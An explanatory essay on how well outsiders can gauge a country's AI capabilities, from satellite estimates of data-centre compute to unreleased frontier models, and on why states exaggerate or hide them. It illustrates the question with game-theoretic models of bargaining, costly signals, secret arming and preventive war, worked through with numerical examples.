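# Why States Overstate or Understate Their AI Capabilities

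## What outsiders can and cannot see of a country's AI

States know more about their own progress in artificial intelligence (AI) than their rivals do, and a state can gain by misrepresenting it. A government that hears a rival has a model far beyond anything public therefore has to decide whether to believe it. The claim may be true, but it may also be a boast, or an honest mistake by an analyst who inferred too much from a new building.

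Private information and incentives to misrepresent, as political scientists call them, make it hard for outsiders to judge a country's AI. Private information is what a state knows about its own strength or willingness to fight that its rival does not. A state has an incentive to misrepresent when it expects to gain from its rival believing something false about it. James Fearon argued in 1995 that the two together can keep rational states from reaching a bargain that both would prefer to war. Here the private information concerns a frontier model, an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time.

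A model is only one part of a country's AI capability, which also includes chips, data centres, researchers, the algorithms they devise, and the use that armed forces and agencies make of the technology. Some of these parts are visible in satellite photographs, while others leave almost no trace abroad.

### From rooftops to classified work

Chips are the easiest part of a country's AI for outsiders to see. Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, comes from specialised chips that use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat, so large AI data centres need cooling machinery that is visible from orbit. Epoch AI, a research group, uses satellite images and permits to produce a public map called *AI data centers*, which covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute across 86 sites in September 2026. Only three of those sites are Chinese, but Globaia's *The Build-out*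 notes that this reflects what open sources can verify rather than where companies are building.

One of the Chinese sites is a campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted and measured the cooling units on the roofs to work out how much heat they could remove. From that they estimated that the computers in four buildings had 286 megawatts (MW) of power available. Nearly identical buildings in another zone of the campus had few or no cooling towers, so they probably hold no powerful AI chips. Coloured smears in one image meant that fans were turning. The site log in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also treats parked cars as a sign that a building had opened.

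No photograph showed the chips themselves, so Cottier and Bye relied on estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed a four-month lag between sale and installation. They arrived at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as the common unit), with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, even though the site is large and conspicuous and Epoch AI had studied it in seven high-resolution images. Epoch AI's researchers told TechSpot that fan speed alone can change a capacity estimate by as much as a factor of two. Some facilities are so obscure that no news story, rumour or database mentions them.

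Satellite surveillance reliably finds facilities above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Eight sites just under that size would together hold about as much compute as Horinger, although running a single training job across separate sites is harder. Satellite images are also unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Outsiders can fill some of the gaps with suppliers' paperwork, news reports and social media posts, all of which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists as methods.

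Sales records help identify who owns AI chips, but only partly. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. It could attribute another 1.12 million only to China as a whole. Between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

Outsiders can see some of a country's AI talent because researchers publish papers, change jobs and speak at conferences, though employers can stop them from publishing or speaking. Governments could watch researchers more closely than the literature suggests. Only two of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include monitoring where researchers work.

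Outsiders can see very little of a country's algorithms. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by specialists in AI and security, notes that rivals can count missiles and other nuclear forces, whereas progress in AI sits in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, and that code is easy to copy or conceal. Because a better training method gets a stronger model out of the same chips, an outsider who counted every chip in a country correctly could still misjudge what its laboratories can do with them.

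Outsiders often learn about AI methods from leaks. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* used a leaked transcript from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, to examine several boasts about domestic hardware, including a claim by the company Meituan that it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Such leaks can be very informative, but they can also be partial or planted, and readers have few ways to tell.

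With released models the outsider's position improves sharply, since anyone can put questions to one and score the answers. Even so, a test shows what the model can do and leaves other things open. In August 2026 a powerful model appeared in public that nobody would admit to making, as Euronews' *Ox Alpha* (2026) related, so its ability was open to inspection while its nationality was not. A report on Chinese models from the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) raises a different doubt. It attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, a strong Chinese release says less about what Chinese laboratories could build unaided. (The finding also flatters American developers, which is a reason to want more than one source for it.)

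Military and intelligence uses of AI are the most consequential and the least visible, Pozniak and Sania (2026) argue in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, because states have strategic reasons to conceal them and suppliers have commercial and contractual reasons to say little. Physical clues don't help much. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two of the contributors to Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military AI are often virtually indistinguishable, so a data centre that serves online shoppers could also serve military targeting staff without looking any different from outside.

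All of this describes what people can learn from open sources. Governments also have spies and intercepted messages, and the House committee's report has a classified annex. Outsiders can't say how much better the secret information is.

### A minimum but never a maximum

A state that wants to show its rivals how good its AI is can establish a minimum level of capability, but it has no comparable way to establish a maximum. If it releases a model that solves a hard problem, everyone knows that it can solve problems at least that hard. But even if it published its best model, opened its largest data centre and swore that there was nothing else, a suspicious rival could still reply that the real programme was somewhere else.

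In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the American developer Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. The proof fills more than 250,000 pages. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Alpöge released it as millions of lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A foreign government can therefore run the check without trusting Anthropic or having access to the model.

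A proof that passes checking shows that the AI behind it has at least a high level of mathematical ability. But the version of Claude involved was an unreleased research model, and a foreign government can't tell from the proof how many attempts failed, how much compute the work used, or how good the same model is at other tasks, such as breaking into networks. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen anonymous sources who say that both Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI hold models far more powerful than anything they have released, and have struggled to make them safe enough for the public. "Far more powerful" is not a measurement. The mathematical results are independent evidence that the unreleased models are more powerful, but not of how much more.

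In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear answer on whether laboratories would release models capable of doing AI research. Half expected laboratories to keep these models internal, and a fifth expected public release. One participant described a likely routine in which a company trains a large model, never sells it, and uses it to produce cheaper models for customers. Outsiders would then see only the weaker models. Some participants also named pressures against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting.

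*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes models that a developer uses internally for privileged tasks from models that are only unreleased, and warns that the abilities of the most advanced unreleased models may be especially hard to assess. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that when companies use their strongest systems for AI research, choices that no outside observer can examine set the pace of future progress. The US government may itself be partly an outsider, since the private information belongs to companies first.

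So the government in the opening question shouldn't dismiss the story merely because nothing public comes close. A few years ago, a laboratory's silence was fair evidence that it had nothing remarkable to sell, but it is much weaker evidence today because developers now have safety reasons to hold models back.

A state shouldn't take a rival's word for its AI capabilities. An official's announcement of a secret breakthrough is cheap talk, a statement the speaker loses nothing by making, whether it is true or false. A costly signal deserves more weight because it is an action that a weaker or less determined state would find too expensive or risky to copy. Giving away a very strong model might be a costly signal if only a state with a better one in reserve would do it. But the House committee regards free distribution as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and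 a state with that motive might give away its best model.

Outsiders can best estimate an upper limit on a rival's AI capabilities by making their own count of its chips. If the rival seems to have far too little compute to train a reported model, the report is less likely to be true. The rival could still have the model if it has hidden sites, rents chips abroad, has found a better algorithm or has copied someone else's model.

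### Who is listening

A claim about national AI has at least four audiences, and they can react to the same sentence in opposite ways.

The rival state has the widest choice of responses. Two states in a dispute usually have a bargaining range, the set of settlements that both prefer to a fight, and a rival that believes its opponent is stronger may accept worse terms within that range. It may instead spend more on its own AI or try to steal its opponent's. The most dangerous response is a preventive attack, an attack or act of sabotage intended to stop the other state from becoming stronger later. States often consider such attacks because of a commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself to keep a bargain once it has grown stronger, so others have little reason to trust its promises of restraint. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, stresses that the progress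 an attacker fears may be real or imagined, and that leaders' beliefs about it matter more for stability than the actual rate of advance.

Governments that set export controls are another audience for a state's claims about its AI. Export controls are legal limits on selling goods or technology to another country, here mainly AI chips and chipmaking tools. When Beijing makes such claims, Washington listens both as a rival and as a government that sets these controls. Officials in The Hague and Taipei matter only in the second role, because the Dutch company ASML is the sole maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of those chips. These governments may tighten controls on a country that looks dangerous, or relax them if its progress suggests that the controls don't work. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next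 for Washington?*, wrote that Chinese advances had left American AI policy at a crossroads. By November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese laboratories were under pressure from export controls and from a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output.

Allies decide whether to buy a partner's models, share intelligence with it, or join its controls against a third country. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release and to organise joint action with allies, according to a Chinese translation of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Under that plan, a Chinese developer that publishes a strong model to win customers would set off a coordinated foreign response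 within days.

A government's audience at home includes voters, investors and the researchers its AI programme needs to recruit. News that the country is ahead can bring pride and money, and news that it is behind can also bring money, because people are alarmed. Either can also lead to demands to slow down. A government can seldom address this audience alone, since foreign analysts read the same speeches.

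### Three policies

A state that decides what to let these audiences believe can lean in one of three directions.

| Policy | What the state does | What it hopes for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstate | Claims or implies more than it has | Deterrence, better terms, investment | Someone asks for proof; the rival speeds up or attacks |
| Understate | Hides or plays down what it has | Time to build, looser controls, a calmer rival | Strength that nobody sees deters nobody; discovery damages trust |
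| Stay vague | Neither confirms nor denies | Caution abroad without a claim that others can test | Rivals assume the worst |

A demonstration can show that a state has at least a certain level of capability, but not that it has nothing more, so overstatement is easier to test than understatement. A state that overstates may be asked for a demonstration, and refusing looks bad even when there are good reasons to refuse. There is no such simple test for a state that understates, because its denials sound the same as those of a state that really is weak. This helps the strong state but is a serious problem for the weak one, whose truthful denials may not be believed.

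Under a policy of deliberate ambiguity, a state leaves others unsure whether it has a capability. Kreps thinks long periods of uncertainty about AI are dangerous in themselves, because states that can't tell what a rival has will prepare for the worst case. The policy therefore suits a state that fears exposure more than it fears those preparations.

None of the three requires an outright lie. In selective disclosure, a state reveals some true facts and withholds others to shape a rival's beliefs. For example, it might publish its best test scores but not mention a shortage of chips. To reduce the resulting mistrust, governments can use confidence-building measures, which are voluntary or agreed steps such as notifications, visits or data exchanges. In AI, these measures still can't establish an upper limit on a state's capabilities, because inspectors who tour a data centre learn roughly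 what it holds but nothing about sites their hosts don't show them.

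## How private information and a motive to lie can block a bargain

War destroys things that both sides would rather keep. Two governments in a dispute could avoid this damage by agreeing on roughly what a war would have given each of them, so it is odd that they sometimes fail to. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, built what later writers treat as the standard model of this puzzle. He asked whether war could happen even if leaders were rational and did not profit from it while their citizens suffered, though he did not deny that leaders are often irrational or that they may profit in this way.

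### The bargaining range

Suppose two states, A and B, are in a dispute whose possible outcomes lie on a line from 0 to 1. A wants the outcome to be as close to 1 as possible, and B wants it as close to 0 as possible. If they are disputing land, each point is the share that A controls.

If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes the whole prize. Fighting also has a cost for each side, cA for A and cB for B. Fearon measures these costs relative to the value of the prize, so a state that cares little about the prize has a high cost even if it would suffer little damage. He calls this kind of war a costly lottery. A expects to get p − cA from it, and B expects 1 − p − cB.

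A therefore prefers any settlement above p − cA to fighting, and B prefers any settlement that leaves A with less than p + cB. The bargaining range lies between those two points and is cA + cB wide, so whenever that sum is positive, there are deals that both sides prefer to war.

In Fearon's example, two players must divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each player (half of $100, minus $20). Neither will accept less than $30, but many splits give both players more than that, and both would prefer any of these to fighting.

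The result assumes that A has some true probability of winning, even if nobody knows it, that the leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the prize can be divided. The last assumption seems doubtful for something like a throne, and the Franco-Prussian War grew out of a quarrel over which prince would get Spain's. Fearon replies that states can nearly always add money or concessions on other matters, so he thinks indivisible prizes explain few wars.

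### When both sides expect to win

The range can vanish if the two players disagree about their chances of winning. If each is certain of victory, both think fighting is worth $80 to them, and $100 can't be split to give each of them $80.

A bargain can fail this way even if neither player is nearly certain of winning. Each insists on at least $100 times its own estimated chance of winning, minus $20, so $100 can cover both demands only if the estimates add up to 140% or less. If both players put their chances at 70%, each insists on $50, and an even split is the only possible deal. At 75%, each insists on $55, and no deal is possible because the demands total $110.

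In general the limit is 1 + cA + cB, so it rises with the cost of fighting. If a fight costs each player $10, estimates that add up to more than 1.2 rule out a deal. If it costs each of them more than $50, the limit is above 2, and optimism can't rule out a deal because two probabilities can't add up to more than 2.

Fearon's historical case is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost sure that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Those estimates add up to nearly 1.5 rather than 1. Russia turned down repeated Japanese offers of compromise because it thought Japan was too weak to do anything but settle. Japan judged the balance more accurately because it had good intelligence on Russian forces and knew how far a decade of reform had improved its own army.

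Fearon argues that states' lack of knowledge about each other can't fully explain why they go to war. Each government knows that the other has information it lacks, so each should distrust its own estimate. If they pooled what they knew, they would arrive at similar estimates, find a deal and avoid the losses of war. Since they sometimes fight anyway, something must be stopping them from sharing what they know.

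### Why nobody believes the answer

What stops them is that each side also wants a good deal. A state that looks stronger or more willing to fight than it is may win concessions or scare off challengers. Other motives push towards concealment. A state may hide its strength because revealing it would expose a weak point or spoil a surprise attack, and it may hide its willingness to fight so as not to look like the aggressor. (Branislav Slantchev later modelled a strong state that feigns weakness.)

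A simple game shows the effect of the motive to exaggerate. Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* uses a version in which A makes B a single offer, and B accepts it or fights. Only B knows whether it is strong or weak. With Fearon's dollar figures, if a strong B wins 70% of the time and a weak B 30%, a strong B will accept $50 and a weak B will accept $10.

| A's offer | If B is weak | If B is strong |
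|---|---|---|
| $50 | B accepts, A keeps $50 | B accepts, A keeps $50 |
| $10 | B accepts, A keeps $90 | B fights, A expects $10 |

A can always buy peace for $50. But if A thinks there is only a 40% chance that B is strong, the low offer is worth $58 to it on average, so A will make that offer even though it expects a 40% chance of war. With these numbers, A makes the generous offer only when it thinks B is more likely than not to be strong.

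A can't learn B's strength by asking, because a weak B gains $40 if A believes it is strong, and so will say that it is. Fearon's proof that cheap talk changes nothing uses this reasoning. If A offered more after some statements than after others, every B, weak or strong, would make the statement that earned the best offer, and A would learn nothing from it. A therefore makes the same offer whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

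The proof assumes that a state loses nothing by making the statement and that A does not choose its offers at random. Fearon also allows that states might build a reputation for honesty if they deal with each other often enough over similar matters. His result concerns statements that the listener can't check. A state can also offer evidence that others can check, such as a computer-checked proof or a released model, but this shows only the minimum that the state can do.

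In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. This was true, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Germany's chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, did not want his country to look like the aggressor, so he hid how far he had backed Austria's plans and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a blunt warning until 29 July, when Austria and Germany could no longer back down easily.

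### Signals that cost something

If other states don't believe what a state says, it can take actions that use up resources or put its leader at political risk. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public promises that a leader would be punished at home for breaking. Such an action is convincing only if a weaker state would be unwilling to copy it.

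Actions that create a real risk of war pass this test easily, since a state that is ready to fight has less to fear from them. A state may therefore rationally risk a war that it doesn't want in order to show that it would fight one. Fearon suggests that leaders in 1914 saw such a large advantage in striking first that a few costly signals were enough to commit both sides to war.

In the dollar game above, a strong B can prove its strength only by fighting, because a weak B would do everything else a strong B does. Fearon thinks that real states sometimes face the same problem, and go to war partly to prove that they are stronger than others believe.

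Proving a capability can also weaken it. Japan could not have convinced Russia of its strength in 1904 without explaining how it planned to win, and the plan would have been much less useful once Russia knew it. Similarly, a government that demonstrates a cyberweapon built with AI shows its rival which vulnerability to patch.

### Fearon's terms applied to AI

In a dispute between the United States and China, the line from 0 to 1 could stand for the future of Taiwan, access to advanced chips, or the limits that each side accepts on its own AI. The "fight" could be a war or a campaign of sabotage or cyberattacks, and its costs depend on which form it takes.

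AI affects the probability p only as far as it helps a state win. Some analysts expect it to help enormously, for example by finding an enemy's missile submarines or making missile defence work. Fearon doubts it. In his paper in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as capable people, will not end the nuclear powers' vulnerability to each other. LawAI, a think tank that works on law and AI, concludes that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world.

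If they are right, all-out war would bring the two countries such heavy losses that both would prefer a wide range of deals to fighting, and even bad misjudgements of each other's AI shouldn't eliminate that range. Sabotage and cyberattacks bring much smaller losses, so the same misjudgements could more easily prevent a deal to avoid them.

A state's private information about AI is mostly what outsiders can't photograph, such as algorithms, unreleased models and military uses. A state can add to the uncertainty by investing in secret. Each government also has private information about its resolve, meaning how much it would endure to get its way.

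Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with than uncertainty about resolve. In the table above, a fixed split of $50 each would have kept the peace whether B was strong or weak, and war came only because A was free to gamble. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, asked whether any procedure could always guarantee peace, allowing for mediators, arbitrators and any number of offers. When states are unsure only about each other's costs of fighting, an arbitrator can guarantee peace by proposing a division that matches the known odds of victory. Both sides prefer that division to war, whatever their costs.

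When states are unsure about strength and fighting costs little, no procedure can guarantee peace. If the cost of a fight falls to $10 each and A's beliefs stay the same, a strong B insists on $60. A thinks it has a 54% chance of winning, so it insists on at least $44. Together they demand $104, more than the $100 available. An arbitrator can't solve this by giving a weak B less, because a weak B would claim to be strong. The information states hide about their AI is largely about strength, so this less hopeful case is the one that applies.

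Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply Fearon's argument to AI. Because AI is hard to count and tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong, they expect governments to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. Two states might go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. The risk would be greater in a crisis, when leaders would be short of time and overwhelmed by AI-generated data, some of it planted by third parties.

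A secret intrusion is a good example of private information. One state may enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already compromised its computer systems. The rival can't correct this mistake without losing its advantage, because the victim would close the breach on learning of it. Both sides might gain from a shared estimate of who would win, but the intruder still has a compelling reason to keep quiet.

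### Would the truth be enough?

Some scholars think private information is a less important obstacle to bargaining than the commitment problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that explanations based on private information account poorly for long wars and give an odd reading of some historical cases. After a few months of fighting, both sides should know who is stronger and settle. If they fight on for years, something else is probably preventing a settlement, and Powell suggests it is the commitment problem.

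Fearon's 1995 article also has a model of this in which neither side has private information. Suppose A and B divide $100 every year, and both value money a year away at nine-tenths of money now, so the whole stream is worth $1,000. The winner of a war takes the whole stream permanently. A has an even chance of winning today, but from next year its chance will be 80%. A war costs B $100.

If B fights now, it expects $400. If it waits, A can give it at most the full $100 this year, and from next year A will be strong enough to leave it only $10 a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most $190, so B attacks. Both would have preferred a permanent even split, but A can't commit to keeping one once it has grown stronger. B attacks to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect A to attack.

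A rapid advance in AI could produce this kind of shift. If A proved to B that its chances of winning a war were about to jump, B would have more reason to attack. A rising state therefore has a motive to hide its progress besides wanting better terms. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower would start a war over such a shift, partly because both have nuclear weapons and partly because leaders tend to treat superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, as science fiction. They are less sure what would happen if one side's AI were visibly improving at explosive speed.

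Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that commitment explanations leave unclear how fighting ever solves the problem that started the war. With AI, the commitment problem is also hard to separate from the information problem, because B has to guess how strong A will become. If B expects A's chance of winning to rise only to 55%, waiting is worth $415 to B, and it stays at peace. Powell may well be right that shifts in power are the deeper cause of many wars, but a false belief about the speed of a rival's AI progress could still determine whether this war happens.

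### Can two rational states both be optimistic?

*Mutual Optimism and War*, by Fey and Ramsay, challenges the argument in a different way. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. Alice rolls a 4 and likes her odds. But Bob would hardly agree to play with a 3 or less, so if he is willing, he must have at least a 4, and the best she can hope for is a tie. Both should therefore refuse with a 4. Once they both know that, a 5 isn't good enough either. Even a 6 can only tie with another 6, and the fee makes a tie a loss, so nobody ever plays.

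Rival states should reason the same way. If the other side is willing to fight, it probably has information that favors its chances, and that willingness alone is a reason for a state to lower its estimate of its own chances. Fey and Ramsay prove that under their assumptions mutual optimism can't cause a war between rational states. They find that the result holds under some kinds of sloppy reasoning, such as taking information at face value.

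But one of those assumptions is that war happens only if both sides choose it, so either can insist on a settlement. Slantchev and Tarar reply that no state can impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight. The assumption fits sabotage and cyberattacks especially poorly, because they need only one willing party. In Slantchev and Tarar's own game, war breaks out only when A is confident that B is weak and B is in fact strong. They call that mutual optimism and conclude that the old explanation is sound.

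Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, answered that where either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor sufficient for one. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as optimism. In the $20 game, A puts its chance of winning at 54% and a strong B puts its own at 70%. These add up to 1.24, which is below 1.4, so there are deals that both would accept on their current beliefs. A makes the low offer anyway because it hopes that B is weak. Two states can therefore end up at war without both being convinced that they would win.

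Real leaders may not reason like Alice and Bob. If they did, Fearon points out, diplomatic records should show them inferring from a rival's stubbornness that it is stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear instance in any crisis, although leaders often revise their views of a rival's resolve. He took this as a sign that disagreements about strength may come more from the difficulty of judging it than from secrets. AI capabilities are very hard to judge, so two governments with the same satellite photographs and test scores could honestly disagree about who is ahead.

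## How secret investment creates uncertainty

States create much of the uncertainty about their strength themselves, because they decide how much to arm and how much of that to do in secret. Fearon (1995) took this private information as given. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, studied pairs of states that start with no secrets and invest in their armed forces before they bargain. In a large class of such models, each state gains by keeping the other uncertain of its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. That would explain why governments spend so much on secrecy and why they often disagree about who is stronger.

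### Why a predictable level of arms can't last

Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019) give a simple model of the problem in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*. In a version with illustrative dollar figures, two states dispute $100. Each secretly decides whether to arm, which costs $14. Both then demand a share at the same time. If the demands total $100 or less, each state gets what it demanded plus half of anything left over. Otherwise, they fight.

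War destroys $20 of the prize, leaving $80 for the winner. Two equally strong states each have an even chance of winning, so each expects $40 from fighting. An armed state beats an unarmed one seven times in eight, so it expects $70.

If neither state ever armed, and both knew it, they would split the money evenly and get $50 each. But either could then arm in secret and get a guaranteed $70 by fighting. That leaves $56 after paying for the arms, which is more than the $50 from splitting, so the unarmed peace breaks down.

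An armed peace breaks down too. Two states that always armed would also settle for $50 each, because fighting would bring them only $40. But a state that secretly didn't arm would save $14 and still get its $50, because its rival would believe it was armed. Secret weapons therefore can't keep the peace in this model. Meirowitz and colleagues quote Dr. Strangelove's complaint that a doomsday machine is pointless if nobody knows about it.

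In the best arrangement the two states can sustain, each arms with a probability of 60%. An armed state then demands $70, and an unarmed one demands $30.

| | Rival is unarmed (40%) | Rival is armed (60%) | Average, minus the cost of arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay unarmed | $50 | $30 | $38 |
| Arm | $70 | War, worth $40 | $38 |

Both choices are worth $38, so neither state gains by changing its plan. Arming would be worth more than staying unarmed if the rival armed less often than this, and worth less if it armed more often. Both states arm 36% of the time, and then both demand $70 and they fight. Each takes that risk because its rival might be unarmed. Private information causes the war, as in Fearon's account, but neither state had any until it chose to arm in secret. Each would be $12 better off if they could agree not to arm and check that the other had complied.

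One exception is when war would be so ruinous that even a state that has armed in secret gains nothing by fighting, so both states can safely stay unarmed. But Meirowitz and Ramsay's *Investing in Failure* describes the 2008 result as an equivalence, meaning that in these models a risk of war and unpredictable arming always occur together.

Game theorists call this kind of unpredictable choice mixing, though defence ministries don't actually set their budgets at random. Meirowitz and colleagues offer two ways to interpret the 60%. A state may have firm reasons for its decision, such as what the arms would cost it, but a rival that can't see those reasons can only estimate how likely each decision is. Alternatively, the 60% may be the chance that a military research programme succeeds, which rises with spending. In that case, the rival is uncertain even if it can see the spending, because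 it can't see whether the research worked.

Direct peace talks may even make war more likely. When Meirowitz and colleagues add such talks to the game, war becomes less likely for any given level of arms. But the danger of fighting another armed state discourages arming, and talks reduce that danger. Both states therefore arm more often, and the overall chance of war rises. The proof covers cases where the cost of arming is neither very low nor very high, war isn't too destructive, and arms give a large advantage. A mediator does better than direct talks by hearing each side separately and sometimes keeping a strong state unaware that its rival is weak.

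### Arms that both sides can see

A rival's arms can be unpredictable even without secrecy. In Jackson and Morelli (2007), *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, two countries choose their arms at the same time, then see each other's forces before deciding whether to attack. Each therefore has to guess the other's arms only when choosing its own.

Unless war is extremely costly or very cheap, the countries again choose randomly among levels of arms. If both arm heavily, neither wants to fight, so either can openly cut its forces a little without provoking an attack. But once forces are low, a country can gain by arming heavily and attacking. Jackson and Morelli show that some levels must be "doves", at which a country is sometimes attacked but never attacks, and others "hawks", at which it attacks doves. There must also be "deterrents", levels that are a poor choice against weak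 opponents but keep stronger ones from attacking.

Wars in this model break out between unequal countries, because a hawk can see when it faces a dove, whereas in the secret version both states that fight are strong. Jackson and Morelli also contrast their result with an earlier model by Powell, in which countries take turns arming and peace lasts forever. They conclude that war remains possible whenever one country can still change part of its arming while the other responds.

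Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, objects that arms in this model don't accumulate from one period to the next, so it describes how many soldiers to employ each year better than it describes stocks of weapons. In Fearon's version, weapons last, and two similar states keep building until neither could win by adding one more unit before the other noticed. If a successful attack needs three times the defender's arms, they can stop at one unit each. If it needs only one and a half times as many, they stop at three, and if it needs 1.1 times as many, at eleven. The stopping point is also higher when states are worse at noticing a rival's sudden build-up, so poor monitoring can make them spend more on arms even if it never leads to war.

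### The target and the deterrer

Neither of these approaches asks what happens when one state may attack to stop another from arming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, built a model of exactly that. A target can secretly invest in a new military capability, and a deterrer would like to prevent it. The basic game has two periods and runs as follows:

1. The target decides in secret whether to invest. The capability will be ready in the second period.
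2. If the target has invested, the deterrer receives a warning with probability d, the detection probability. If the target has not invested, no warning comes.
3. The deterrer either attacks, which stops the capability from arriving, or offers the target a share of the prize.
4. If there was no attack, the deterrer makes a new offer in the second period, when a target that has armed can demand more.

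The deterrer never offers more than the target could get by fighting. The target therefore arms to improve the second offer, and if there is an attack, it loses only that improvement and whatever it spent on arming.

Three quantities, all measured as fractions of the prize, determine the outcome. The effect of arming, g, is the extra share the target will be able to demand, discounted because it arrives later. The destruction caused by preventive war is c, and the cost of investment is k.

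If g is no larger than k, arming isn't worth the money and the target doesn't do it. If g is larger than k but smaller than c, the target arms and the deterrer lets it, because a war would cost more than it saved. When g exceeds both, the deterrer will attack whenever it receives a warning, and peace depends on how likely that warning is. A target that arms keeps its gain only if it escapes detection, so it will not arm, and the deterrer will have no reason to attack, if

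(1 − d) × g ≤ k.

When detection is worse than this, neither side can follow a predictable policy. If the target always armed, the deterrer would always attack, and arming would be a waste. If the target never armed, the deterrer would ignore the absence of a warning, and the target could arm with a good chance of success. Each therefore mixes in the proportion that leaves the other with no better option. In a slightly simplified form, Debs and Monteiro's formulas are:

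- chance that the target arms = c / [dc + (1 − d)g]
- chance that the deterrer attacks without a warning = 1 − k / [(1 − d)g]
- overall chance of war = 1 − k / [dc + (1 − d)g]

Suppose arming has an effect (g) of 0.4, a preventive war costs (c) 0.2, the investment costs 0.1, and the chance of detection (d) is 50%. Then dc + (1 − d)g is 0.1 + 0.2, or 0.3. The target arms with probability 0.2/0.3, or two-thirds. The probability of peace is 0.1/0.3, or one-third, so the probability of war is also two-thirds. When the deterrer gets no warning, it attacks half the time.

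In twelve such disputes, the target would typically arm in eight, and the deterrer would detect four of those and attack. In the remaining eight disputes, the deterrer would detect nothing, although four of the targets would have armed. Unable to tell which ones had, it would attack in half of these disputes, hitting two armed targets and two unarmed ones. Two of the eight wars, or a quarter, would therefore be against a state that had not armed, as in Iraq in 2003.

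The deterrer in those two wars has read the evidence correctly. Without a warning, there is an even chance that the target has armed. Attacking lowers the deterrer's payoff by 0.2 and has a one-in-two chance of preventing a loss of 0.4, so attacking and waiting are equally good. Arming and not arming are also equally good for the target, because arming lowers its payoff by 0.1 and brings in 0.4 only in the quarter of cases where it escapes both detection and an attack the deterrer makes without a warning.

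With the other figures unchanged, better detection has the following effects.

| Chance of detection | Target arms | War | Share of wars against an unarmed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 25% | 57% | 71% | 40% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 25% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 6% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | none |

Debs and Monteiro prove that war and mistaken war both become less likely as detection improves. In this example, the risk of war falls slowly, then drops from about 60% to zero when the detection rate reaches 75%. Below that rate, the target arms more often as detection improves, because the absence of a warning reassures the deterrer more when warnings are more reliable. The target can therefore arm more often before the deterrer finds it worthwhile to attack without a warning. A modest investment in spying might thus increase arming even as it reduces the number of wars.

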